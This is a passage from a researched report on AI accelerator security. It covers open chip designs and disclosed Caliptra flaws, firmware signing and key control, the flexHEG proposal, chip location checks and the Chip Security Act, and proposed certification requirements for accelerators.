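Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. The Heartbleed flaw sat for about two years in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library used across the web, before researchers reported it in 2014. People usually need a reason to look for flaws. Microsoft paid NCC Group to do so, and Raspberry Pi offered a public bounty for breaking the secure boot of its RP2350 microcontroller. That contest produced five different attacks, according to CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*.

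Volunteers sometimes find possible flaws in published designs. A reader of the Baochip's design commented under Huang's post that its encryption circuit seemed to use an outdated defence against side channels, one that researchers had shown to be insecure in 2005. The reader could not have noticed this from a data sheet. Huang, who hadn't designed that circuit, replied that the reader could well be right.

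AI has made reading code much easier. In 2025, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to help analyse Intel's source code (*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, 2026). The five-month joint review found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has fixed, according to CRN's *Intel*. The worst would have let an untrusted operator completely defeat TDX's protection.

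In May 2026, Caspia announced 10 critical and over 50 high-priority findings from running its AI-assisted software on Caliptra's chip design. Caspia was advertising the software at the time and gave details of only one type of finding, in which a disturbance to the chip could push a controller into a protected state. The findings are warnings from an automated check, and Caspia didn't present a working attack. The numbers can't be compared with NCC Group's, because NCC Group reviewed the firmware of an earlier version. But Caspia's project does show an advantage of publishing a design, since an outside company can then analyse it without asking permission.

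### How far fixing lags behind finding

Finding more possible flaws improves security only if someone checks each one and fixes those that are real. When Caspia announced its results, it was still working with industry contacts to share them and develop fixes. Fixes can be slow even for known flaws in open projects. Kisliakov and colleagues noted little progress on a publicly reported problem with Caliptra's restarts.

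Two Caliptra flaws from 2026 give a rough idea of the time needed. NVIDIA's offensive security team found one in the runtime firmware, rated 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The firmware misread the result of one of its checks, so an attacker could install unverified firmware on the chip's second processor during an update. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) shows that the project reserved an identification number for the flaw on 8 April and published the details on 23 June, 76 days later. Corrected versions were listed by then, but each chip vendor still has to add the fix to its firmware, and each operator has to install it.

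The other flaw is in the read-only boot code, so an update can't remove it from finished chips. Lutra Security reports that the flaw was published in August, 56 days after its number was reserved, and lists boot code version 2.1.2 as unaffected. A company that hasn't yet manufactured its chip can switch to that version. The only complete fix for chips already made with version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 is to replace them.

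Raspberry Pi had the same problem with the RP2350. The winning attack disturbed the chip, causing it to disable one pair of processor cores but leave another running with full debugging access. Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) reported that no mitigation existed, because the fault was in the silicon. Raspberry Pi added mitigations in a later revision of the chip, but these don't protect earlier chips.

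AI is likely to widen the gap between finding hardware flaws and fixing them. It can help people find flaws and write corrections faster, but it can't speed up the months-long process of manufacturing a new chip by nearly as much.

### Whether the reviewed version is the one running

A review goes out of date when the product changes. Both 2026 flaws are in functions that Caliptra gained later, so NCC Group could not have found them in 2023. SAFE allows labs to review only the differences between releases, which makes frequent reviews cheaper. But a small change can make an old assumption false, such as which parts of the chip can write to a certain area of memory.

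The boot code flaw also undermines attestation, the usual way of checking which firmware version is running. During an update, Caliptra reads new firmware from a staging area in memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the boot code didn't check whether the address it received was in that area. An attacker who controls the second processor's firmware can supply the address of unprotected memory, wait for Caliptra to verify the firmware there, and change it before Caliptra loads it. Attestation still gives the hash of the original, approved firmware.

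A customer could have a reproducible build, an independent review and a public log, all for the same hash, and still not know that the device was running something else. The attack is difficult, and the project scored the flaw at 5.6 out of 10. On some chips, the runtime flaw might have let an attacker take over the second processor first, though nobody has publicly demonstrated the two flaws together.

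### What attackers gain

Attackers can read published code too, and they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed or not yet fixed. Huang explains that evaluators under Common Criteria, an international security certification standard, consider how much effort an attack would take. An open chip can therefore score lower than a closed chip with the same flaw if publication makes the flaw easier to find. Big customers such as banks and governments require certificates, so the scoring gives vendors a reason to keep their designs secret.

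Secrecy slows attackers down, but it has often failed to stop determined ones. It did not stop Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors or the NVIDIA team's attack on AMI's management firmware. AI will probably shorten the delay, because it can help people analyse compiled firmware as well as source code. Secrecy also keeps out people who would report the flaws they find.

Publication therefore helps defenders most when they can still act on the findings. For replaceable firmware, that depends on how quickly the vendor and the operators install fixes. Read-only code and circuits are best published before manufacture, when fixing a flaw takes some engineering work instead of a new chip. A flaw discovered after manufacture gives attackers a lasting advantage, although customers who learn of it can stop trusting the affected chips with their most valuable models.

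## Who controls the keys: vendor, owner or government

Published source code lets outsiders read what a chip's firmware does now, but the holder of the signing key decides what the next version will do. Whoever checks the attestation reports decides what happens to a chip that fails the check. The same mechanism can therefore protect the vendor, the owner or a government, depending on who fills these two roles.

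AI labs rely on signature checks to keep intruders' firmware off their GPUs, but NVIDIA has also used such checks against its own customers. In 2021 it halved the Ethereum mining speed of its RTX 3060 graphics card and had the card's firmware, driver and silicon authenticate one another so that owners couldn't remove the limit. A government could use the same kind of check to stop an exported chip from running outside approved countries, even against its owner's wishes.

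| Who signs firmware | Who checks the chip | Who gains protection | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and owner | Owner | Owner | Intruders, even with one stolen key |
| Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Owners who want to remove a limit |
| Vendor, under a state's rules | Regulator | State | Owners who want to break the rules |

### When only the vendor signs

If only the vendor can sign firmware, the owner can choose among the signed releases but can't write a new one or remove a function. The advantages are that the vendor knows the hardware best and can issue a fix without waiting for anyone's approval, and most owners probably don't want to run a signing service. But the owner has to trust the vendor, its key storage and the government it answers to.

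A government might not need new hardware to control AI accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that modified firmware could make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly authorised them. An owner could decline to install that firmware, but would then probably miss the security fixes in all later releases.

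### When the owner must sign too

Dual signing, which Caliptra supports, gives the owner a veto over firmware releases. If a government orders a vendor to sign a release that disables chips in a certain country, an owner whose key is already burned into the chips can withhold the second signature, and the chips keep running the old release. The veto doesn't help a cloud customer, who holds neither key.

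An owner's veto over firmware releases also hinders a regulator, because the owner could block a release that enforces a new rule. A regulator can overcome this by having firmware expire. The owner may still refuse the new release, but the chip stops working when the old one expires. An owner therefore needs to know whether the firmware has an expiry date to judge how much control a veto gives.

### When several rivals must agree

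Two states that distrust each other won't accept a chip that either of them can reprogram alone. The chip could instead accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group have signed it. With five members, the choice of threshold works out as follows:

| Signatures needed | Members who can impose an update together | Members who can block one together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
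| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A high signing threshold protects each member from the others but makes security fixes easier to block. It becomes dangerous when combined with expiry, because if all five members must sign, a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing.

Petrie and Aarne would set different approval requirements for different kinds of update. Renewing the current firmware might take two signatures, while changing the rules might take all five. The chip can easily detect a renewal because the code's hash stays the same. A security fix changes the hash, so the members would have to read the source code to check that nobody had hidden a rule change in the fix.

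### Selling a chip

When an owner sells a chip, the buyer needs the seller's control over it to end. In a well-designed transfer, the seller erases all data and signs a message that names the buyer's key. The chip checks the signature, replaces the seller's key with the buyer's and derives a new owner identity. The buyer then requests an attestation report to check the firmware, the debug history and the minimum security version. OpenTitan has a similar procedure, in which the current owner can unlock the chip for one named successor.

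Keys in fuses are harder to transfer because nobody can reset a fuse. AMD's Platform Secure Boot, for example, lets a server maker tie an EPYC processor permanently to its own signing key. A second-hand processor tied this way won't start in another maker's server.

The seller of a used chip may have gone bankrupt or lost the key that controls it. If the vendor can override the previous owner, it can also take control of chips that their owners have not sold. If anyone with physical access can reset the chip, a thief can reset it too. Wiping every secret during the reset limits the damage, because the thief gets working hardware but not the model weights.

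Some restrictions have to stay in force after a chip is sold. For example, a location rule that ended when the chip was sold would be useless against smuggling. Buyers therefore need a way to read a chip's rules before paying for it.

### When the vendor stops signing

Ordinary secure boot has no expiry date, so a chip whose vendor goes out of business keeps running the last signed release. The chip's owner can't fix flaws that researchers find later. If the firmware does expire, the chip stops working.

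The vendor could publish its private key so that owners can maintain the firmware themselves. On a chip that checks only the vendor's signature, this would let any intruder sign firmware too. Publishing the key is safer if the chip also requires the owner's signature. It would be better for the vendor to transfer its signing authority to the owner, but if the first check is in read-only code, designers have to provide for the transfer before manufacture. Owners would also need copies of the vendor's certificates and reference values, because attestation often depends on the vendor's servers.

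### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system, flexHEG, for rivals who want to make verifiable promises about AI. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Suppose two states agree to limit the size of their training runs, but neither will let the other inspect its data centres. They would need an inspector they both trust, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find one. FlexHEG would instead use hardware to check that each state keeps to the limit.

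It has two main parts. The *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read the data and instructions going in and out. The *secure enclosure* surrounds both chips and the memory. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

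Guarantee processors could check a training limit of 100 units by each counting the calculations on its own chip and signing the total. If the counts for four chips were 20, 25, 15 and 30, the processors would add them to get 90 and report only that the run stayed under 100. The other state would learn that its rival had kept the agreement, but not the exact size of the run or anything about the model.

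A claim about past training needs less protection against tampering than a promise about the future. For past training, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that tampering with many devices would leave evidence. But a state that promises never to exceed a limit could later break open the enclosures and accept being caught, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker gets around the limit.

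The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, and the parties decide who may set them, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if one is missed. That would keep security fixes current, but whoever approves the updates could withhold them.

### Why flexHEG has to be open

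Its designers require open source and auditability because a chip's maker might have added a back door that spies on other users or switches off their chips, or left a deliberate flaw that lets its own side cheat. A state that can't examine the design has no good reason to accept a report from a rival's chip, or to put that chip in its own data centre.

Building the guarantee processor deep into an accelerator makes it harder to disconnect but also harder for outsiders to audit, since most of the surrounding chip is proprietary. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it a separate block whose design the maker can publish. Another option is to replace the server's network card with one containing the processor. The checks would then not depend on the accelerator's internal workings, and a company other than the accelerator's maker might be able to build the card. The parties would still have to verify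 that the factory had followed the published design.

### How far flexHEG has come

Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the accelerator. Such a device can help show how hard a chip is working, but it doesn't provide the data access flexHEG needs for detailed claims about training. In April 2025, they still listed a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects.

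They wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimated that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, the transition would take until early 2029 at best and 2033 at worst. Retrofitted parts and firmware changes would be faster but easier to attack or harder to audit.

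Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from the top.

### How a location check works

Checking a chip's location requires much less than flexHEG does. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 400 kilometres of the server by cable. Over fibre, a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away.

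A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it from the chip can leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

### The case for the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes how smugglers usually declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and reship the chips from there, relying on exporters having no technical means to check. GeoComply stands to gain because it sells location checks, but NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told senators on 3 December 2026 that computers containing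 the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would also help exporters because the US export-control office could approve more sales. Without the checks, the Fund says, the office must either restrict sales broadly or tolerate large-scale smuggling.

Opponents of the mandates include the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which argues that the required functions would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The feasibility objection looks weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which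 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's staff had told him the company could track its chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. But the company has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described to the Senate as a way to verify the identity and location of chips. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it.

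The bill may also require less than its supporters and critics suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Commerce would have up to a year to require a mechanism for exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, but Rehman objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move the evidence first.

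### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill.

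The US defence bill, whose text was released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). It takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). As of these reports, the House could vote within days, but the tracking requirement was not yet law.

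### Location checks and kill switches

A location check shows where a chip is but can't stop it from working, as a kill switch can. The passages Rehman quotes require a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, and don't mention disabling it. Foster wants to go further, and Reuters reported before the Act was introduced that he planned to keep chips from starting without a valid export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

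NVIDIA rejects that kind of control. In August 2025 it said that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, and Taipei Times (2025) quotes it as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A published licence check wouldn't be secret, so this objection doesn't apply to Foster's proposal. The stronger objection is that even a publicly known kill switch is dangerous. A thief who stole the licensing key might be able to extort thousands of data centres at once, and a failure of the licensing service could stop them by accident.

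A location check carries less risk because a false reading doesn't by itself stop a chip. But a vendor with sole control of the firmware could later add a rule that stops any chip in the wrong place, so an owner who accepts the check has reason to care who can sign updates.

### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 GPU for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, as well as claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

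The suspicion remains unproven but was understandable, because days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that US officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better. NVIDIA could be telling the truth about the H20 while the US government was considering such features for later chips.

An open, auditable design would settle some of these disputes better than others:

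| Claim | What an audit could establish |
|---|---|
| The current firmware has no remote shutdown command | Largely settles it, if auditors can rebuild the signed file and confirm that the chip runs it |
| A location check reveals only the chip's approximate position | Largely settles it, since auditors can read the code and inspect the messages |
| The silicon has no hidden back door | Gives partial evidence, because a factory can depart from the design |
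| Location checks create no new vulnerabilities | Can find flaws but can't prove that none remain |
| The vendor will never add a kill switch | Can't settle it, though an owner's veto over updates would help |
| Location checks will stop China from using the chips | Can't settle it, because a Chinese company could rent chips in a permitted country |
| A government should be able to disable exported chips | Can't settle it, because this is a political choice |

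If NVIDIA had published the H20's firmware in a form that others could rebuild, China's regulator could itself have checked for a shutdown command. The regulator would still have had reason to worry about the next release, because NVIDIA would sign it under American law. Requiring the chip's Chinese owner to sign each update as well would reduce that worry, as long as the old firmware didn't expire. But the owner could also block a tracking feature that the US government required, so the two governments would probably disagree about whether requiring the owner's signature made the chip more secure.

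## What an open standard would have to require

An open standard needs requirements that a laboratory can test on a real product and mark as passed or failed. "The firmware must be secure" is too vague, but a lab could test in an afternoon whether a chip refuses firmware whose security version is below the stored minimum. Two governments could agree on what a lab should be able to check even if they never agree on who should sign the chip's updates.

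### Eight requirements

Known failures, and gaps in what customers can check today, suggest eight requirements.

| Requirement | Problem behind it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage: the device checks and measures the firmware of every processor in it | NVIDIA hasn't explained how the H100 checks SEC2's firmware | Alter each firmware file and see how the device responds |
| Rollback protection at every stage of start-up | An operator can reload old firmware on AMD's Milan processors and extract the root seed | Raise the minimum version, then try older firmware for each stage |
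| Recovery from corrupted firmware | A chip that rejects tampered firmware may be unable to start | Corrupt the firmware, or cut the power during an update |
| Reference values that don't depend on the vendor's service | NVIDIA supplies both the H100's firmware and the hashes for checking it | Complete an attestation check with the vendor's servers blocked |
| A public list of the registers that stay reachable in confidential mode | The host can read 1,042 register fields on the H100, mostly unexplained | Scan the device for registers that the list omits |
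| Stated physical limits | Cheap devices on the memory bus defeat processors whose makers exclude such attacks | Try the attacks that the vendor says the product withstands |
| Independent review of each release | Two Caliptra flaws were in functions added after its 2023 review | Compare the hash in the review with the one the device reports |
| A deadline for disclosure and repair | AMD saw no need to act on the Milan extraction | Compare the dates of the report, the fix and the publication |

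Complete coverage requires two tests, because a device can check firmware signatures correctly and still measure the firmware incorrectly. In the first test, the lab changes one byte of a firmware file and keeps the old signature, and the device should not run the file. In the second, the vendor signs a harmless altered version, and the device should run it and report a different hash. The vendor also has to list every processor that runs firmware so the lab can tell when it has tested them all. The baseboard management controller (BMC) and the network cards need their own assessments, since they often come from other companies.

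A verifier that checks reference values offline and never contacts the vendor can't detect that the vendor has revoked a stolen key. To address this, customers could download signed revocation lists, and the standard could set a maximum age for them, such as seven days.

In the register test, the lab should try writing as well as reading, which Gu and colleagues' scan didn't do.

The standard would have to set its repair deadline in days. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", which a lab can't measure. The Caliptra project published its runtime flaw, with corrected versions listed, 76 days after reserving an identification number for it. Under a 90-day limit counted from the report, a common period in security research, the project would have been on time if it had received the report no more than two weeks before reserving the number.

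A vendor cannot repair read-only code in finished chips, whatever deadline a standard sets. For flaws in that code, the standard could require the vendor to name the affected chips and mark them in the data that verifiers use, so that a customer's software can refuse them. Under such a rule, AMD would have had to tell cloud customers that a report of up-to-date firmware on its Milan chips no longer rules out a dishonest operator.

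The list doesn't require a device to be checked continuously while it runs, although Rowhammer shows why that would help. The draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, extends attestation to running systems but describes the practice as "largely undefined". Until there is an agreed method, a lab can't test whether a device meets such a requirement. The vendor could at least state whether its guarantee covers bit flips in memory, such as those Rowhammer causes.

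### Existing standards and their gaps

| Requirement | Closest existing standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | NIST SP 800-193 requires a check before firmware runs, DICE ties keys to code, and SPDM carries measurements | SPDM makes measurements optional and lets the vendor decide what most of them contain |
| Rollback protection | SP 800-193 requires a way to block unauthorised rollback, and Caliptra has a counter in fuses | A chip maker can turn Caliptra's counter off |
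| Recovery | SP 800-193 and Caliptra's subsystem | SP 800-193 only recommends logging the attack and notifying someone |
| Reference values | The IETF's attestation roles and draft manifest format allow suppliers other than the vendor | Nobody is obliged to supply them, and outsiders can't rebuild closed firmware |
| Register list | TDISP locks a device's configuration before the customer accepts it | Customers still don't know what each register does |
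| Physical limits | Caliptra's threat model | It covers only the Caliptra block |
| Review of each release | OCP SAFE | Vendors take part voluntarily and can keep a bad report private |
| Repair deadline | SAFE reviewers report flaws to the vendor | The vendor decides what to fix |

Most of the technical methods already exist, but vendors can leave them out. A new standard could therefore be mainly a *profile*, a short document that selects parts of existing standards and makes them compulsory. For example, it could require every accelerator to support SPDM measurements, report its security version and debug state, and come with a public list of what each measurement covers.

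Some of the standards are already designed to work together. CHIPS Alliance specifies an interface that lets the part of a chip that answers SPDM requests have Caliptra sign the reply with a DICE key. Recovery is less settled. Caliptra's specification follows the Open Compute Project's recovery procedures, but version 2.1 still has a note to add links to those procedures because they were in draft.

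### The NSA's guidance on chip manufacture

Meeting the eight requirements wouldn't show that a factory built the chip its designers intended. On 25 August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published two reports on that problem. One catalogues deliberate threats to a chip during design and manufacture (in 18 categories, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*), and the other recommends defences. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists both reports with the agency's earlier advice on custom chips for defence systems.

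NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance. A component's level depends on how much a failure of the whole system would harm the country and how critical the component is to that system. The August guidance covers level 1, and reports on the other two levels are due later. Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, explains that level 1 applies where a failure would meaningfully reduce a US government capability but leave essential ones available.

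Defence programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. For any step outside that process, under the guidance, a programme should identify the threats it faces and choose from several defences, including limiting who can change design files, planning how to verify and test the chip, and examining circuits bought from other companies. Caliptra would count as one of these circuits for an accelerator maker that adopts it.

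The guidance excludes firmware and software, and generally does not address confidentiality. It is written mainly for packages with a single chip, whereas the H100's package contains a processor and separate memory chips. A defence programme could use some of the advice when buying accelerators, but following it would not satisfy any of the eight requirements.

### TRACE

Two open proposals from 2026 deal with what happens above the firmware. One, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), defines a signed record of the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in August.

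Linux Foundation (2026) credits the work to AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. Technology Innovation Institute (2026) lists Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. NVIDIA appears in neither list. The backers aren't entirely independent of one another, since Intel's investment arm and the institute's parent organisation both invested in OPAQUE in a funding round that OPAQUE (2026) announced in February. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work under the Linux Foundation's governance.

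*TRACE v0.1*, the draft released in June, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record contains hashes of the model's weights, the agent's policy and the transcript of its tool calls. It also lists the type of protected hardware and its measurement, the verifier's verdict, the data's confidentiality class and a link to an entry in a public append-only log. TRACE reuses existing formats for most of this, such as the IETF's Entity Attestation Token for the record itself.

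TRACE depends on the chip's attestation, so an operator with the root seed of an AMD Milan processor could produce a false hardware measurement, and a record built on it would look valid. Anyone can check a record without contacting its issuer, but the vendor still has a role, since the sample record's link for reference values leads to an AMD web address.

The TRACE draft lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and the H100 as supported platforms, with a general format for confidential GPUs planned for version 0.2. It links to software that produces the records on these platforms, but gives no test results from real chips. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is a poor measure of how many organisations use TRACE because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

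### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's other proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, is for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on their own servers. It keeps the model's weights encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets agreed conditions (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Pogorelec names no backer besides OPAQUE.

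The key release works much as it would for a lab renting an H100, with a nonce, attestation reports and a temporary key. The new part is the manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and required hardware evidence. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key server, both sign the manifest. The key server also stores the approved manifest's identity. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest with weaker conditions and sign it with their own keys.

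The customer's machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This requires a clock that the operator can't slow down and software that erases the key from memory. Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python program can't establish on its own that the key has been erased.

OPAQUE has published a pre-1.0 specification, a Python toolkit and 91 tests. The public demonstration runs in a single ordinary Python process with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key for the approved software and withheld it for an altered version. The tests also use invented processor certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

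OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. That is evidence that the method can work on real chips, but the public tests do not check a builder's hardware. Pogorelec recommends a separate test on the machine where the builder plans to run the model.

The manifest can't make up for weak hardware or carelessly written software. A key server would still accept a report signed with a key extracted from a chip. If the approved serving software has a function that exports the weights, the customer can use it. The builder still needs trustworthy reference values and reviews to decide which measurements belong in the manifest.

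### The H100 assessed

The table applies the eight requirements to the H100 as publicly documented. "Unknown" means the public evidence described so far doesn't settle the question.

| Requirement | H100 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | Unknown | The FSP and GSP start-up checks are public, but the check on SEC2's firmware isn't |
| Rollback protection | Unknown | A valid signature doesn't by itself stop an old release from running |
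| Recovery | Unknown | Secure boot can refuse bad firmware, but that doesn't show that the GPU can restore a good version |
| Reference values | Unmet | Customers can compare hashes locally, but the values come from NVIDIA and outsiders can't rebuild the closed firmware |
| Register list | Unmet | NVIDIA hasn't published what each readable register does |
| Physical limits | Met | NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the chip package |
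| Review of each release | Unknown | A buyer would need a review of the exact firmware version |
| Repair deadline | Unknown | NVIDIA has a team that receives reports, but that doesn't commit it to a date |

NVIDIA may well have built rollback counters and a recovery system into the H100, but an auditor can't assume it did. NVIDIA could settle most of the five unknowns by publishing documents or letting a lab run the tests.

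The mark for physical limits is generous, because the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", and two labs could easily disagree about what counts as sophisticated. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra is more precise. It covers an attacker who probes the pins of the package or pours liquid nitrogen over it, but not one who removes the lid.

Each release would need its own review, even if outside researchers have tested earlier ones. Gu and colleagues tested one version of the video BIOS with two versions of the driver, and NVIDIA can change either. An assessment could also extend beyond a single GPU, because NVIDIA supplies a toolkit that can attest its switches as well as its GPUs.

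An H100 that passed every test could still be installed in a server with a Milan processor, whose attestation report the operator can forge. A certificate would therefore have to specify the processor and its firmware as well as the GPU.

### A hypothetical accelerator with Caliptra

Suppose a company builds an accelerator with Caliptra 2.1 in subsystem mode, integrates it correctly and keeps the rest of its firmware closed. The table shows what a buyer could conclude from those facts alone.

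| Requirement | Caliptra itself | The rest of the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | Met, with boot code 2.1.2 or later | Met for firmware that Caliptra loads, unknown for firmware that a driver loads later |
| Rollback protection | Met, unless the chip maker turned it off | Unknown |
| Recovery | Met | Met for firmware that Caliptra loads |
| Reference values | Unknown, because this needs a reproducible build | Unmet |
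| Register list | Met, because the design is public | Unknown |
| Physical limits | Met | Unknown |
| Review of each release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repair deadline | Unknown | Unknown |

This accelerator does better than the H100 wherever the answer can be found in Caliptra's published design. The buyer still knows little about the closed firmware that manages the model's memory. Caliptra can't settle the last two rows for either accelerator, because they depend on what companies promise to do after selling the chip.

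CHIPS Alliance expects attackers to disturb a chip's power supply or measure its electrical signals, but lists countermeasures only as a "strong recommendation", so a chip maker could leave them out.

In passive mode the accelerator would get no credit for recovery, because Caliptra would leave recovery to another part of the system. CHIPS Alliance argues that this doesn't weaken security, since an attacker with physical access can defeat recovery wherever it is. That is a fair point about physical attackers, but a remote attacker, who can't physically tamper with the board, can still corrupt the firmware and make recovery necessary.

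### A narrow standard or a broad one

Caliptra is a narrow standard. CHIPS Alliance wants the same block in processors, GPUs, network cards and drives, and eventually in memory modules and power supplies. Makers of such different products would struggle to agree on much more than how a chip proves its identity and measures its code. This narrow scope leaves important parts, such as the fuse hardware in passive mode, to each chip maker.

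Customers can't use TDISP until the processor, the device and their software all support it. A standard that needs support from every company in the chain may give customers no benefit for years.

A vendor could meet five of the eight requirements without new silicon, by publishing reference values and a register list, stating its physical limits, commissioning reviews and committing to a repair deadline for accelerators already in service. Complete coverage, rollback protection and recovery depend partly on circuits and read-only code, so a chip that lacks the necessary hardware or code may never pass. A first version of the standard could make the other five requirements compulsory for current products and all eight for new designs.

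Buyers might still treat a narrow certificate as proof of general security. Publishing a result for each requirement, as in the tables above, would show them the gaps.

Assurance levels would help match effort to risk. A company that runs a freely available model may need much less assurance than one that stores the weights of a frontier model. Participants at a January 2026 workshop also asked for tiered assurance, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026). But if the lowest level earns the same label as the highest, many vendors will probably stop at the lowest.

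### Who could certify a product

Vendors could test their own products, as OPAQUE does with its 91 checks. Siddique states that these checks are a self-test, not independent certification. Self-testing is cheap and catches honest mistakes, but it does not protect against a vendor that hides a flaw.

The Open Compute Project is probably the organization best placed to start. It already approves labs, covers accelerators and keeps a public repository of reports. To certify products against the eight requirements, it would have to add pass or fail results and stop vendors from withholding bad ones. It could also choose the lab for each review, so that vendors couldn't pick a lenient one.

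CHIPS Alliance leaves certification outside Caliptra's specification, though it mentions NIST's programme for validating cryptographic algorithms as one kind of certification that a root of trust might have. That programme can usefully show that a chip computes signatures correctly, but this covers only a small part of the list of requirements. Common Criteria has a much wider scope and government backing, but its scoring can penalise open designs.

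Firmware changes too often for a lab to repeat a full assessment each time, so most releases would get only a review of the changes, as SAFE allows. The certifier could then publish the hash of each approved release, and a customer's verifier could reject firmware with any other hash.

Chinese and American buyers might not accept verdicts from labs in each other's countries. Because the tests would be public, each government could appoint its own lab and compare results. If one lab found an unlisted register and the other didn't, they could repeat the scan together. Reviews of closed source code would be harder to share, because a vendor may refuse to show its code to a lab in a rival country, or its own government may forbid it.

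Someone also has to require certification. Participants at NIST's workshop suggested procurement requirements, which would make certification a condition of government purchases. AI companies could do something similar by listing only certified firmware in a Weight Custody Manifest, so that a customer who wanted the model would have to buy an accelerator with certified firmware.

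## Obstacles for vendors and users

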